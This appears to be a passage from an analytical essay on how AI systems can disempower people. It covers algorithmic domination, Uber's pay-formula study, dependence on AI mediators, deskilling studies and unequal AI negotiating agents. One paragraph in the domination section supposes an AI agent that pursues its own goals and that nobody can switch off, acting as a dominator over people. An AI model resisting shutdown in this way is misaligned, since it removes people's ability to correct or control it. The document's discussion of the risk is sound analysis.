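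### Whether an AI system can dominate anyone

On one account, domination means living at the mercy of another's will. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate. They think automated government could even reduce domination, because it leaves officials less discretion and keeps hunger, mood and pride from affecting their judgement. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to influence the bank's officials and challenge the results, because otherwise the algorithm transmits the will of its makers.

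Maas also looks for the people behind the system, and treats talk of technology dominating people as shorthand. The dissertation is slightly inconsistent on this point, since it also suggests that an algorithmic system can count as an agent because its state changes depending on whom it interacts with. That test is too broad, because an automatic door would pass it. The 2022 paper divides the people involved into developers, users who deploy the system, and end-users about whom it produces a result. It then borrows a principle from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi: if one person needs another's action to reach a goal, the second has power over the first. A loan applicant needs the bank's approval, the bank relies on the software, and the software reflects its developers' choices. The developers and the bank together therefore have a lot of power over the applicant, though no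 single programmer does.

The dissertation applies this to healthcare, where the end-users include patients. Maas cites software that was meant to predict who needed extra care but consistently scored Black patients too low. These patients did not choose the software and usually cannot avoid it without giving up the care. Maas traces the domination of end-users to three sources: developers make the important decisions, the systems are hard to explain and therefore hard to challenge, and the economic and legal order favours developers.

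Developers who consult patients during development still hold this power if they decide whom to invite and which suggestions to adopt. Maas proposes that the law require an independent party in the design process to advise on whom to include and to check that developers took participants' views into account. Participants could then contest how developers used their contributions.

Maas's argument is about who holds power and doesn't measure how patients fare. Maas writes that regulators already control innovation in healthcare so closely that it would be incorrect to speak of domination there, yet counts AI systems used in healthcare among the main examples of domination. A hospital's AI tool fits both descriptions. Whether its developers dominate patients depends on which of their decisions a medical regulator reviews and whether a patient can get a decision reopened.

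Systems that learn from data raise a further difficulty because they may behave in ways nobody intended. If a patient misses treatment through a statistical accident, whoever could correct the error and is free to leave it alone still has power over her, even though nobody planned it. If nobody can correct it, she has lost control without anyone else gaining it, so there is no dominator. But an AI agent that pursued its own goals and that nobody could switch off could itself be a dominator on Bales's account of domination, which allows AI systems to hold power. Whether philosophers credited such an agent with a will would make little practical difference to the people living under it.

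### Whether a right to leave is a cure

Operators often point out that nobody has to use their systems, and a right to leave can check their power. If couriers can easily move to a rival, an operator that mistreats them loses workers. Maas's case of the several banks rests on the same reasoning. The reasoning fails for hospitals, courts and welfare offices, where the only way to leave may be to move to another country.

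Platform work lies in between. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a dispute between the trade union FNV and Uber over whether drivers were employees, as Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) records. The court found that six drivers who had joined Uber's side were self-employed. According to Allwork.Space's *Dutch court rejects employee status for Uber drivers* (2026), the court cited their investment in their vehicles and their freedom to choose their hours and refuse rides. These powers count against describing every driver as helpless.

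A driver who can refuse any ride and choose his own shifts may still have no say in the formula that prices every ride. The London driver in Sharp's report chooses his own hours, yet finds that he has to work when passengers want to travel and that Uber is his only realistic source of work. Uber would also lose little if he left, as long as many others were waiting for jobs. A right to leave protects a person who has somewhere better to go, and it restrains the operator only if enough people can use it at once. Dependence, the next form of disempowerment, concerns how much a person would lose by leaving.

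### What happened when Uber changed its pay formula

Uber used to calculate fares in the UK from time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and the rest of the country followed by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so Uber's share varies. Drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid.

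*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared the periods before and after the change. Some 258 UK drivers used their right under data protection law to get a copy of the data Uber held about them. They did this through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and shared the data with the researchers. It covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers chose what to measure after discussions with organisers and a workshop with 15 drivers.

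A British employment tribunal, later supported by the Supreme Court, defined working time as all the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. The table gives hourly pay under both definitions, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel and insurance.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, waiting time included | £22.20 | £19.06 |
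| Hourly pay, waiting time excluded | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |

Pay fell by 14% under the tribunal's definition and by 3% under Uber's, so most of the fall came from extra unpaid waiting. The figures imply that paid work fell from about 60% of drivers' logged-in time to about 53%.

According to BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber did not recognise the study's figures and called some claims "totally false". It also said that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, and that its average weekly share had remained stable for several years. The study partly supports the claim about Uber's share, since the mean stayed at 25%. Both the BBC and the university's own summary, University of Oxford's *Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off*,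 reported a rise from about 25% to 29% without explaining that this was the median. Both figures can be correct. For example, if Uber keeps 35%, 29% and 11% of three fares, its median share is 29% and its mean share is 25%.

Although Uber's mean share of fares stayed stable, the fares it took more from changed. It kept more than half of some fares and lost money on others, and its share tended to be larger on expensive trips. The amount it kept per hour that a driver spent on trips, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, so this comparison is less reliable than the one for pay.

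Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Those whose pay did not fall tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered. This fits the drivers' suspicion that refusing jobs led to fewer offers, but the difference was small and could have other causes.

Drivers' experience also became less useful for predicting their pay. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on each year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay the following year, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but the one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 for 2024. Drivers could therefore relearn the system in time, but would have to do so again after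 the next change.

The study is good evidence that these drivers' pay got worse and that Uber's share began to vary, but weaker evidence that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. No comparison group stayed on the old formula, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' own behaviour may all have changed at the same time. If many new drivers joined in 2023, for instance, waiting times would have grown under any formula. The records also lack usable data on Uber's share for the year just before the change. The sample is small beside the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be more likely to have had trouble with the company.

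For the republican argument, why pay fell matters less than who could change it. Uber replaced the formula on its own, and one driver at the workshop remarked that they had all agreed to it because they had no other option. The first premise would have been just as true if pay had risen by 14%. Uber says in its defence that drivers see the price of a trip before accepting it, but being able to decline a trip gives them no say in the rule that sets the price.

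The second premise is harder to establish, because Uber does face some checks. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against it in a data protection case over automated dismissals. When Uber failed to comply, it was ordered that October to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each additional day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international arm brought a collective action over dynamic pay and work allocation on behalf of drivers in seven countries, according to Richardson's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* (2026). The organisation claims that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, but no court has yet tested that figure. It also alleges that Uber subjects drivers to solely automated decisions in breach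 of EU data protection law, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

So there are some checks on Uber's power. But the collective action came more than three years after the new formula, and drivers needed an organisation with lawyers to bring it. Maas argues that control by a third party is not enough unless the people under the power can direct that control in some way, and a driver whose pay falls this week has little ability to do so. The courts have made Uber's power more accountable without giving drivers a say before it is used. The EU's Platform Work Directive may give drivers a quicker way to challenge decisions, if its right to human review works in practice.

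### Signs in a system design

An operator's record of good behaviour cannot show whether its power is unchecked, but contracts, software permissions and complaint procedures often can.

| What to find out | Sign of unchecked power | Sign of a working check |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change rules, prices or access? | One party can do it alone, by a software update or under a general clause in the contract | The change needs the agreement of the people it affects, or of a body they help to choose |
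| How much notice do people get? | The change takes effect at once, or people discover it from its results | They learn of it early enough to object, bargain or find other work |
| Who can stop or reverse the change? | Only the party that made it | A court, regulator or union can, and an affected person can set this in motion |
| What does misuse cost the operator? | Nothing, or less than it gains | Compensation, penalties or the loss of people it needs |

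The hypothetical delivery company shows every sign in the middle column if it can rewrite its fee formula overnight, owes no explanation and has new couriers waiting to join. Adding a courier panel would change little if the company appointed the members and could ignore their advice. A power to act alone is not always a bad sign, because the company may need to suspend a courier's account within minutes if a customer reports an assault. In that case, it matters whether the suspension ends automatically unless someone independent confirms it, and whether the courier is paid for the lost days if the report was false.

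The power may also belong to a company other than the one named on the app. If the delivery company rents its allocation model from a supplier that can change it without asking, the delivery company can guarantee its promises to couriers about how work is allocated only as far as its contract binds the supplier.

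## Depending on an AI mediator

How much a person would lose by leaving a system depends on her alternatives. This matters most where she has to go through an AI mediator to get something she needs, for example when her landlord accepts repair requests only through a chatbot.

Whether an AI system is a tool or a mediator depends more on the arrangement it is used in than on the software. The same language model is close to a tool when a tenant drafts letters with it on her own laptop, and a mediator when it is her landlord's only point of contact. If she reports a leak to the landlord's chatbot, she cannot see how it ranks her request, and if she stops using it, the leak goes unrepaired. A telephone line that nobody answers doesn't change this, because in practice she still has to use the chatbot. A pocket calculator also stands between its owner and an answer, but the owner can check a sum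 on paper, and the calculator keeps working if its maker goes bankrupt.

A week-long outage of the chatbot would hurt tenants without giving anyone power over them. More often, though, dependence gives someone else power.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson objected to statements such as "X is powerful". The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so he treated power as a property of a relation between two parties. In his theory, one party's dependence on another rises with how much the first wants what the second controls, and falls with how easily the first can get it elsewhere. Power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other, and

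$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}.$$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. A has this power even if A never makes a demand. Emerson left later research to establish exactly how the strength of B's want and the availability of alternatives combine to determine dependence, but he insisted that any assessment include what B would have to give up to use the alternatives.

The simplest way to measure a person's dependence on an AI mediator is to subtract the value of their best alternative from the value of what they can get through the mediator. Suppose a tenant can get her roof repaired through her landlord's housing assistant, which is worth 100 to her. Going to the office counter instead would be worth 80, after allowing for the bus fare and the wait, so her dependence on the assistant is 20. The landlord then closes the counter, leaving a letter to head office, worth 20, as her best alternative.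 Her dependence rises to 80, even though the assistant works exactly as before and she still gets 100.

Closing the counter makes it harder for her to refuse what the landlord wants. Suppose the assistant starts asking for her bank statements before it files a repair, which lowers its value to her from 100 to 50. If the counter were open, she would refuse and take the bus there, because that option is worth 80. With the counter closed, she hands over the statements, because refusing would leave her with only 20. Her dependence also grows with her stake, so if the leak is over her child's bed and every outcome counts double, her dependence after the closure rises from 80 to 160.

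Dependence can also rise because a service gets better, which the last row of the table adds.

| Situation | Through the assistant | Best alternative | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter open | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Counter closed | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Counter open, much better assistant | 160 | 80 | 80 |

By Emerson's equation, the landlord has the same power in the last two situations. But if the much better assistant disappeared, the tenant would fall back to the 80 she had before anyone built it, whereas she would fall to 20 if the assistant disappeared after the counter closed. Her dependence shows how much the landlord could demand, but we need the value of her best alternative to tell whether her position has worsened.

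Landlords also depend on tenants. Emerson defined a power advantage as the difference between the two parties' power, so a landlord who would struggle to let an empty flat has less of an advantage than one with a waiting list. If both sides depended on each other equally, neither would have an advantage, but each could still have a lot of power over the other.

Emerson identified four changes that reduce an imbalance of power. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, find other ways to get it, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. The tenant still needs a dry bedroom, and a landlord with 5,000 flats has little reason to value one household's goodwill. Her remaining options are to find another way to get a dry bedroom or to join with other tenants in an association.

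He distinguished all four from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes her values until a demand hurts less. A tenant who decides that she never cared about the privacy of her bank statements feels better, and would report higher satisfaction in a survey, but she is just as exposed to the next demand.

### How alternatives disappear

Alternatives can disappear without anyone planning it. Each tenant who switches from the counter to the assistant gains 20. Once nine in ten have switched, the landlord is paying two clerks to serve a handful of people a day, and closes the counter. Each tenant who switched made a sensible choice, but together they made everyone more dependent on the assistant. A tenant who reads poorly and never used the assistant loses most, because she loses the counter and gained nothing from its replacement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the same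 possibility for whole societies, where individually reasonable decisions to delegate could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions.

A third party can also shift the balance of power between two others. Emerson imagined two children who are each other's only playmate and take turns deciding what to play. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The other child has not changed, but he now needs his friend more than his friend needs him, and Emerson predicted that he would gradually give in to his friend more often. Couriers are in a similar position when their platform finds a new pool of recruits.

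Emerson also expected people under a monopoly to welcome new suppliers, as in his example of a town of home builders with a single lender. New suppliers can help when mediators operate in an open market, as assistants that search for flights do. They help less when people can reach an organisation only through its mediator. A rival company can help the tenant write a better letter, but only the landlord can reopen the counter. Apparent alternatives may also fail together, for instance if two competing assistants run on the same supplier's model.

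### Records that stay behind

A tenant may have a good alternative and still find it hard to switch assistants, because the old one holds her history. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes relationships in which one party can record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared past far better than the other. People usually forget most of what they said to each other, which limits how far either can use it. A company's AI can keep every conversation with a customer and select which parts to bring up. This differs from ordinary secrecy because the customer took part in those conversations. In one of the paper's scenarios, a customer disputes a refused loan, and the provider cites archived conversations for which she has no comparable record.

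Dorri and Zwick apply Emerson's theory directly, treating access to the shared past as what the company controls. They expect dependence to grow when people cannot take their history to another provider, when one assistant covers many parts of life, and when users come to believe they could not manage without it. Suppose that after the counter closes, a charity offers the tenant another assistant. It would be worth 90 to her with her five years of repair requests, but only 60 without them. If she can't get the records out of the landlord's system, her dependence on that system is 40 instead of 10.

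Dorri and Zwick's paper is conceptual. They offer propositions for others to test and report no data of their own, so they do not estimate how many people stay with an assistant because of what it remembers. They propose that higher switching costs of this kind help leading companies keep their customers, and that rights to move data and common technical standards weaken the effect. They also propose that an assistant's memory improves people's well-being up to a point and then reduces it, as they begin to feel watched.

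Some of the proposed remedies conflict. Dorri and Zwick recommend time limits on what systems store. These would protect a tenant from an embarrassing remark she made four years ago, but would also delete the evidence that her roof was already leaking then. They also recommend giving both sides the same access to the records, which would serve her better in a dispute with her landlord. She could reduce the imbalance herself by saving every message, though few people do this when a service seems to work.

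### Skills that fade or never form

Losing a skill can make people more dependent on an AI mediator even when every alternative remains available. An open counter, for example, is less useful to a tenant who has forgotten how to argue her case there. The most direct evidence that working professionals lose skills this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

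In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed *without* AI in the three months before and after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

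The study was observational, and Zhou's main worry is that the patients in the two periods differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so this difference should have led doctors to find more in that period, not fewer. But the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect how many they found. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed.

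*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

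| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations while researchers measured their performance in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, doctors at a hospital that permanently stops using AI should regain what they lost. An outage is closer to the Polish situation, because the doctors were using AI the day before.

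The Norwegian trial may also have missed a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout, which could have hidden any decline. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on such skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

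Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. They also did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

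Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, which do the work without waiting for questions.

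*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing sudden withdrawal. The researchers gave people a series of fraction problems. A random group had an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who lost the assistant solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. The group that lost the assistant also skipped more of them.

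The first experiment probably overestimated that gap. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The second experiment selected people using a test taken before the AI was introduced, and the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% and the control group 77%. Most of the loss was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while people who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

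Self-selection also makes that comparison harder to interpret. People who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the control group, although the two groups worked under much the same conditions. Presumably, more able or more motivated people chose not to use it. Each session also lasted only about 15 minutes, and participants were paid the same whether or not they solved anything, so some may have given up more readily than they would at work.

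Price may influence how quickly people come to rely on such help. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. An operator that offers its assistant free for a year may therefore weaken users' ability to manage without it before charging them.

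None of these experiments shows that whole professions are losing their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but do not show what they have learned. Output is a poor measure of learning, because a programmer who learns from AI and one who merely copies it can submit the same code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, concludes that AI-free contests help distinguish the two.

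### The case for delegating

Handing tasks to an AI often makes people feel more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Most of the researchers worked for Google's Jigsaw unit or the firm Gemic. The experience participants reported most often was being better able to shape their own lives. A father in Singapore who had known nothing about autism services used a chatbot to work out what to ask his son's clinicians, and no longer felt out of control.

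In Emerson's terms, this father has gained an alternative. He used to depend on clinicians for both treatment and explanations, and now he can get explanations from a chatbot. An AI mediator can therefore reduce dependence on one party while creating dependence on another. Whether he is better off depends on how easily he could replace the chatbot, and at present he could probably switch to another within minutes.

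The study is good evidence of how these users felt, but it does not establish what they gained. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used AI every day, which excluded anyone who had tried it and given up. The researchers warn that feeling more agency may not bring material benefits or lasting ability. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions than in other areas of life. Several worried about becoming dependent, including one man who stopped himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

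People with unstable lives and little support perceived the largest gains. One woman, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends, called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist and advisor. According to Emerson's account, such users are also likely to be the most dependent, because they have the fewest alternatives. They may keep using a chatbot even when it serves them badly. Another participant's chatbot said it would make a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. This kind of emotional reliance can also affect judgement, which is a separate form of disempowerment.

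### When dependence is a loss

Oberman disagrees with Sharma and colleagues about whether people who rely on satellite navigation have lost power. Under Emerson's theory, the answer depends partly on what alternatives those people have. A sailor near the coast with a chart, a compass and a spare receiver has lost little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, but a crew in mid-ocean whose only receiver has failed would benefit greatly from that skill.

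It also matters whether anyone can exploit the dependence. If two people depend equally on a service, the one whom the operator can single out is at greater risk. A satellite receiver only picks up a broadcast signal, so the satellites' operators could degrade the signal for a whole region but cannot offer one sailor worse terms. A housing assistant can identify each tenant and treat them differently.

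Everyone depends on other people's work, mostly through ordinary division of labour. Someone who cannot bake is not under the baker's control, because he can buy bread elsewhere and the baker needs customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues similarly that delegating to AI is not enough to disempower people if they still have effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

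Dependence on a mediator disempowers a person if losing it would leave her worse off than in the comparison case and she could neither replace it in time nor influence whoever controls it. How much time she has depends on the service, since a family can wait a week for a new recipe app but not for a new way to call an ambulance. By this test, the tenant who has a much better assistant and an open counter depends heavily on the assistant but has lost nothing. The tenant whose counter has closed has lost power, even if her assistant never fails.

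A harder case is a blind man who uses an AI that describes whatever his phone's camera sees. At first he only gains, because losing the AI would return him to his previous life. Two years later, he has taken a job that requires the AI and dismissed the assistant who used to read to him. Losing the AI would now leave him worse off than before he had it, even though he made every decision himself and each was a good one. Practising without the AI would not help him, so he needs a second supplier or a contract that guarantees enough notice to find one.

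### Signs in a system design

The most direct check is a *withdrawal test*, in which the operator switches the mediator off for some people and observes what they can still achieve. The operator should measure how well people manage by the old route before introducing the mediator, because this can't be measured afterwards. The tenant would score 80 before the assistant existed, 100 with it, and 20 without it once the counter has closed. Her dependence is the difference between 100 and 20, and the decline in what she can achieve without the assistant is the difference between 80 and 20. Where an interruption could harm someone, the operator can run a drill with invented cases instead.

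The test works only if the mediator is really off. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. The test must also cover many people at once, since a route that works for one person may fail for a crowd. If the landlord's counter can handle 40 people a day, a single tenant cut off from the assistant gets help that afternoon, but if all 5,000 households need the counter at the same time, the last of them waits 125 working days.

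A route around the AI mediator has to reach someone who can decide. If a clerk types the tenant's question into the same assistant and reads out the reply, the tenant has no alternative. An inspector can test the route by sending someone with a real problem to the counter and timing how long it takes to resolve. If the landlord can close the route without asking anyone, that is a warning sign.

Portable records should let a person continue with another service from where she stopped. The tenant's records should include her requests, the landlord's replies and promises, the dates, and any conclusions the system has drawn about her, in a form another service can read. Only a successful transfer shows that the records are portable, since a download button might produce 900 unsorted pages that save her little work.

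Staff and users also need to practise the fallback. A hospital can schedule some examinations without AI, and a landlord can have its clerks handle a few repairs each week from start to finish. But practice alone may not preserve a skill. The Polish doctors continued to perform some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. An operator that relies on a fallback therefore has to measure how well people perform it and compare the results with those from before the AI was introduced.

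## Having a weaker AI agent than the other side

A tenant and her landlord each use an AI agent to negotiate the rent for her lease renewal. The landlord would accept as little as $900 a month, the tenant would pay up to $1,100 before moving out, and the agents agree on $1,060. Nobody threatened her, she could have rented elsewhere, and she chose to let an agent bargain for her. She may still be paying more than she had to, because the landlord's agent bargains better than hers.

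Suppose someone could rerun the negotiation with different agents:

| Tenant's agent | Landlord's agent | Rent agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Stronger | $1,060 |
| Same ability | Same ability | $1,020 |
| Stronger | Weaker | $980 |

Her weaker agent costs her $40 a month compared with equal representation. Even with equal agents, she would pay $20 more than the $1,000 midpoint, because the landlord has other applicants and so has the stronger bargaining position. But if she would have paid $1,080 by haggling with the landlord's agent herself, her weak agent has saved her $20 a month.

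### Availability, quality and quantity

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number.

*Availability* is whether someone can use an agent at all. She can use one only if a provider offers it where she lives, the law allows it, she can afford it, and it works in a language she knows. An agent also needs software that lets its language model act, for example by sending messages or making payments, so access to a model alone is not enough.

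*Quality* includes how well the agent reasons and plans, how fast and reliable it is, and which outside tools it can use. It also includes *disposition*, meaning the agent's behavioural tendencies. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Two agents can be equal in one respect but differ greatly in another. For example, a landlord's agent might reason no better than the tenant's but have access to every rent agreed in the district.

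*Quantity* is the number of agents a person can run. The landlord could have fifty agents looking up rents for competing properties while the tenant's only agent drafts an opening offer. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a stronger one, especially if they differ from one another, but extra copies of the same agent soon add little.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technology because they are delegates rather than tools. A spreadsheet helps the tenant work out what she can afford, but she still does the bargaining. An agent makes the offers and concessions for her. Someone who runs many agents is therefore more like an employer directing a workforce than a worker with a better tool. Agents also compete directly with each other, so they may settle contests that people's own choices used to decide.

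Neither feature is entirely new, since lawyers also act for clients and bargain with each other, and rich clients can hire more of them. The larger change is that running another copy of an agent costs far less than hiring another lawyer, which makes it worthwhile to bargain over as little as $40 of rent. Lower costs could help either side, and experiments have begun to show when the quality of the agents determines who gains.

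### Anthropic's office marketplace

The most direct evidence involving real people and goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the AI company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Its model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

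Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about this difference, or which market would count, until they had completed a survey. The market that counted was an all-Opus one, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People brought in the goods and exchanged them.

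The table shows Anthropic's estimates for people with Opus compared with people with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Difference with the stronger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
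| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The difference in the chance of a sale narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference in satisfaction was well short of it. Each price difference is about a fifth of the median price ($12) and about an eighth of the mean price ($20.05), which is the better comparison for an average effect. Some individual gaps were much wider. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

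Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for buyers of the same item, so much of it probably reflects differences in what they bought. Anthropic assigned models at random but could not randomise which deals took place. If Opus agents found keener trading partners, even the estimates for identical items may overstate how much better they haggled, though someone choosing an agent would also value its ability to find a keen buyer.

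People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Two limitations weaken these results as evidence that people lose without noticing. With only 28 people, a real preference for Opus could have gone undetected. The fairness scale also runs in two directions, so deals unfair to buyers and deals unfair to sellers can average out to 4. However, participants could see their results from all four markets when they answered. An ordinary customer would see only one price and would have even less chance of noticing a loss.

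Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to the chance of a sale or the price a buyer paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also initially asked for about $26 more, and the difference was not significant once Anthropic accounted for this. People chose their own instructions, so this part of the study was not randomised.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap belongings with colleagues, and one of them told his agent that he did not want to seem like "a haggler". Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive. A landlord with thousands of flats would have more to gain from finding weaknesses in other people's agents, so the gap could be larger in a rental market. Both models came from Anthropic, so the experiment could not show what happens when agents from different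 companies trade with each other.

Anthropic's employees traded again in *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which they exchanged books across six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions, the model again mattered more than the instructions. Agents told to be tough did have a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users, so even a very good model may represent someone poorly if she finds it hard to explain what she wants.

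### When a stronger model gets the better deal

Simulations can test many more pairings of models than an office market can. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations between nine models over electronics, vehicles and homes. The models are now old, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less, than when the same strong model acted for both sides. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these figures mostly reflect home sales. Weaker models also made basic mistakes. One of the smallest exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, and some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price.

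These differences have persisted as models have improved. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) compared six models available in late 2025. In one game, the item had cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, and each model played 120 times in each role. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet sold well but bought badly. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general benchmarks but performed very differently in the negotiations, so a general ranking is a poor guide to choosing a negotiating agent.

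*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) presents the largest challenge to a simple reading of Project Deal. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Greater ability did prevent contracts that lost money for one party. The least capable models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best.

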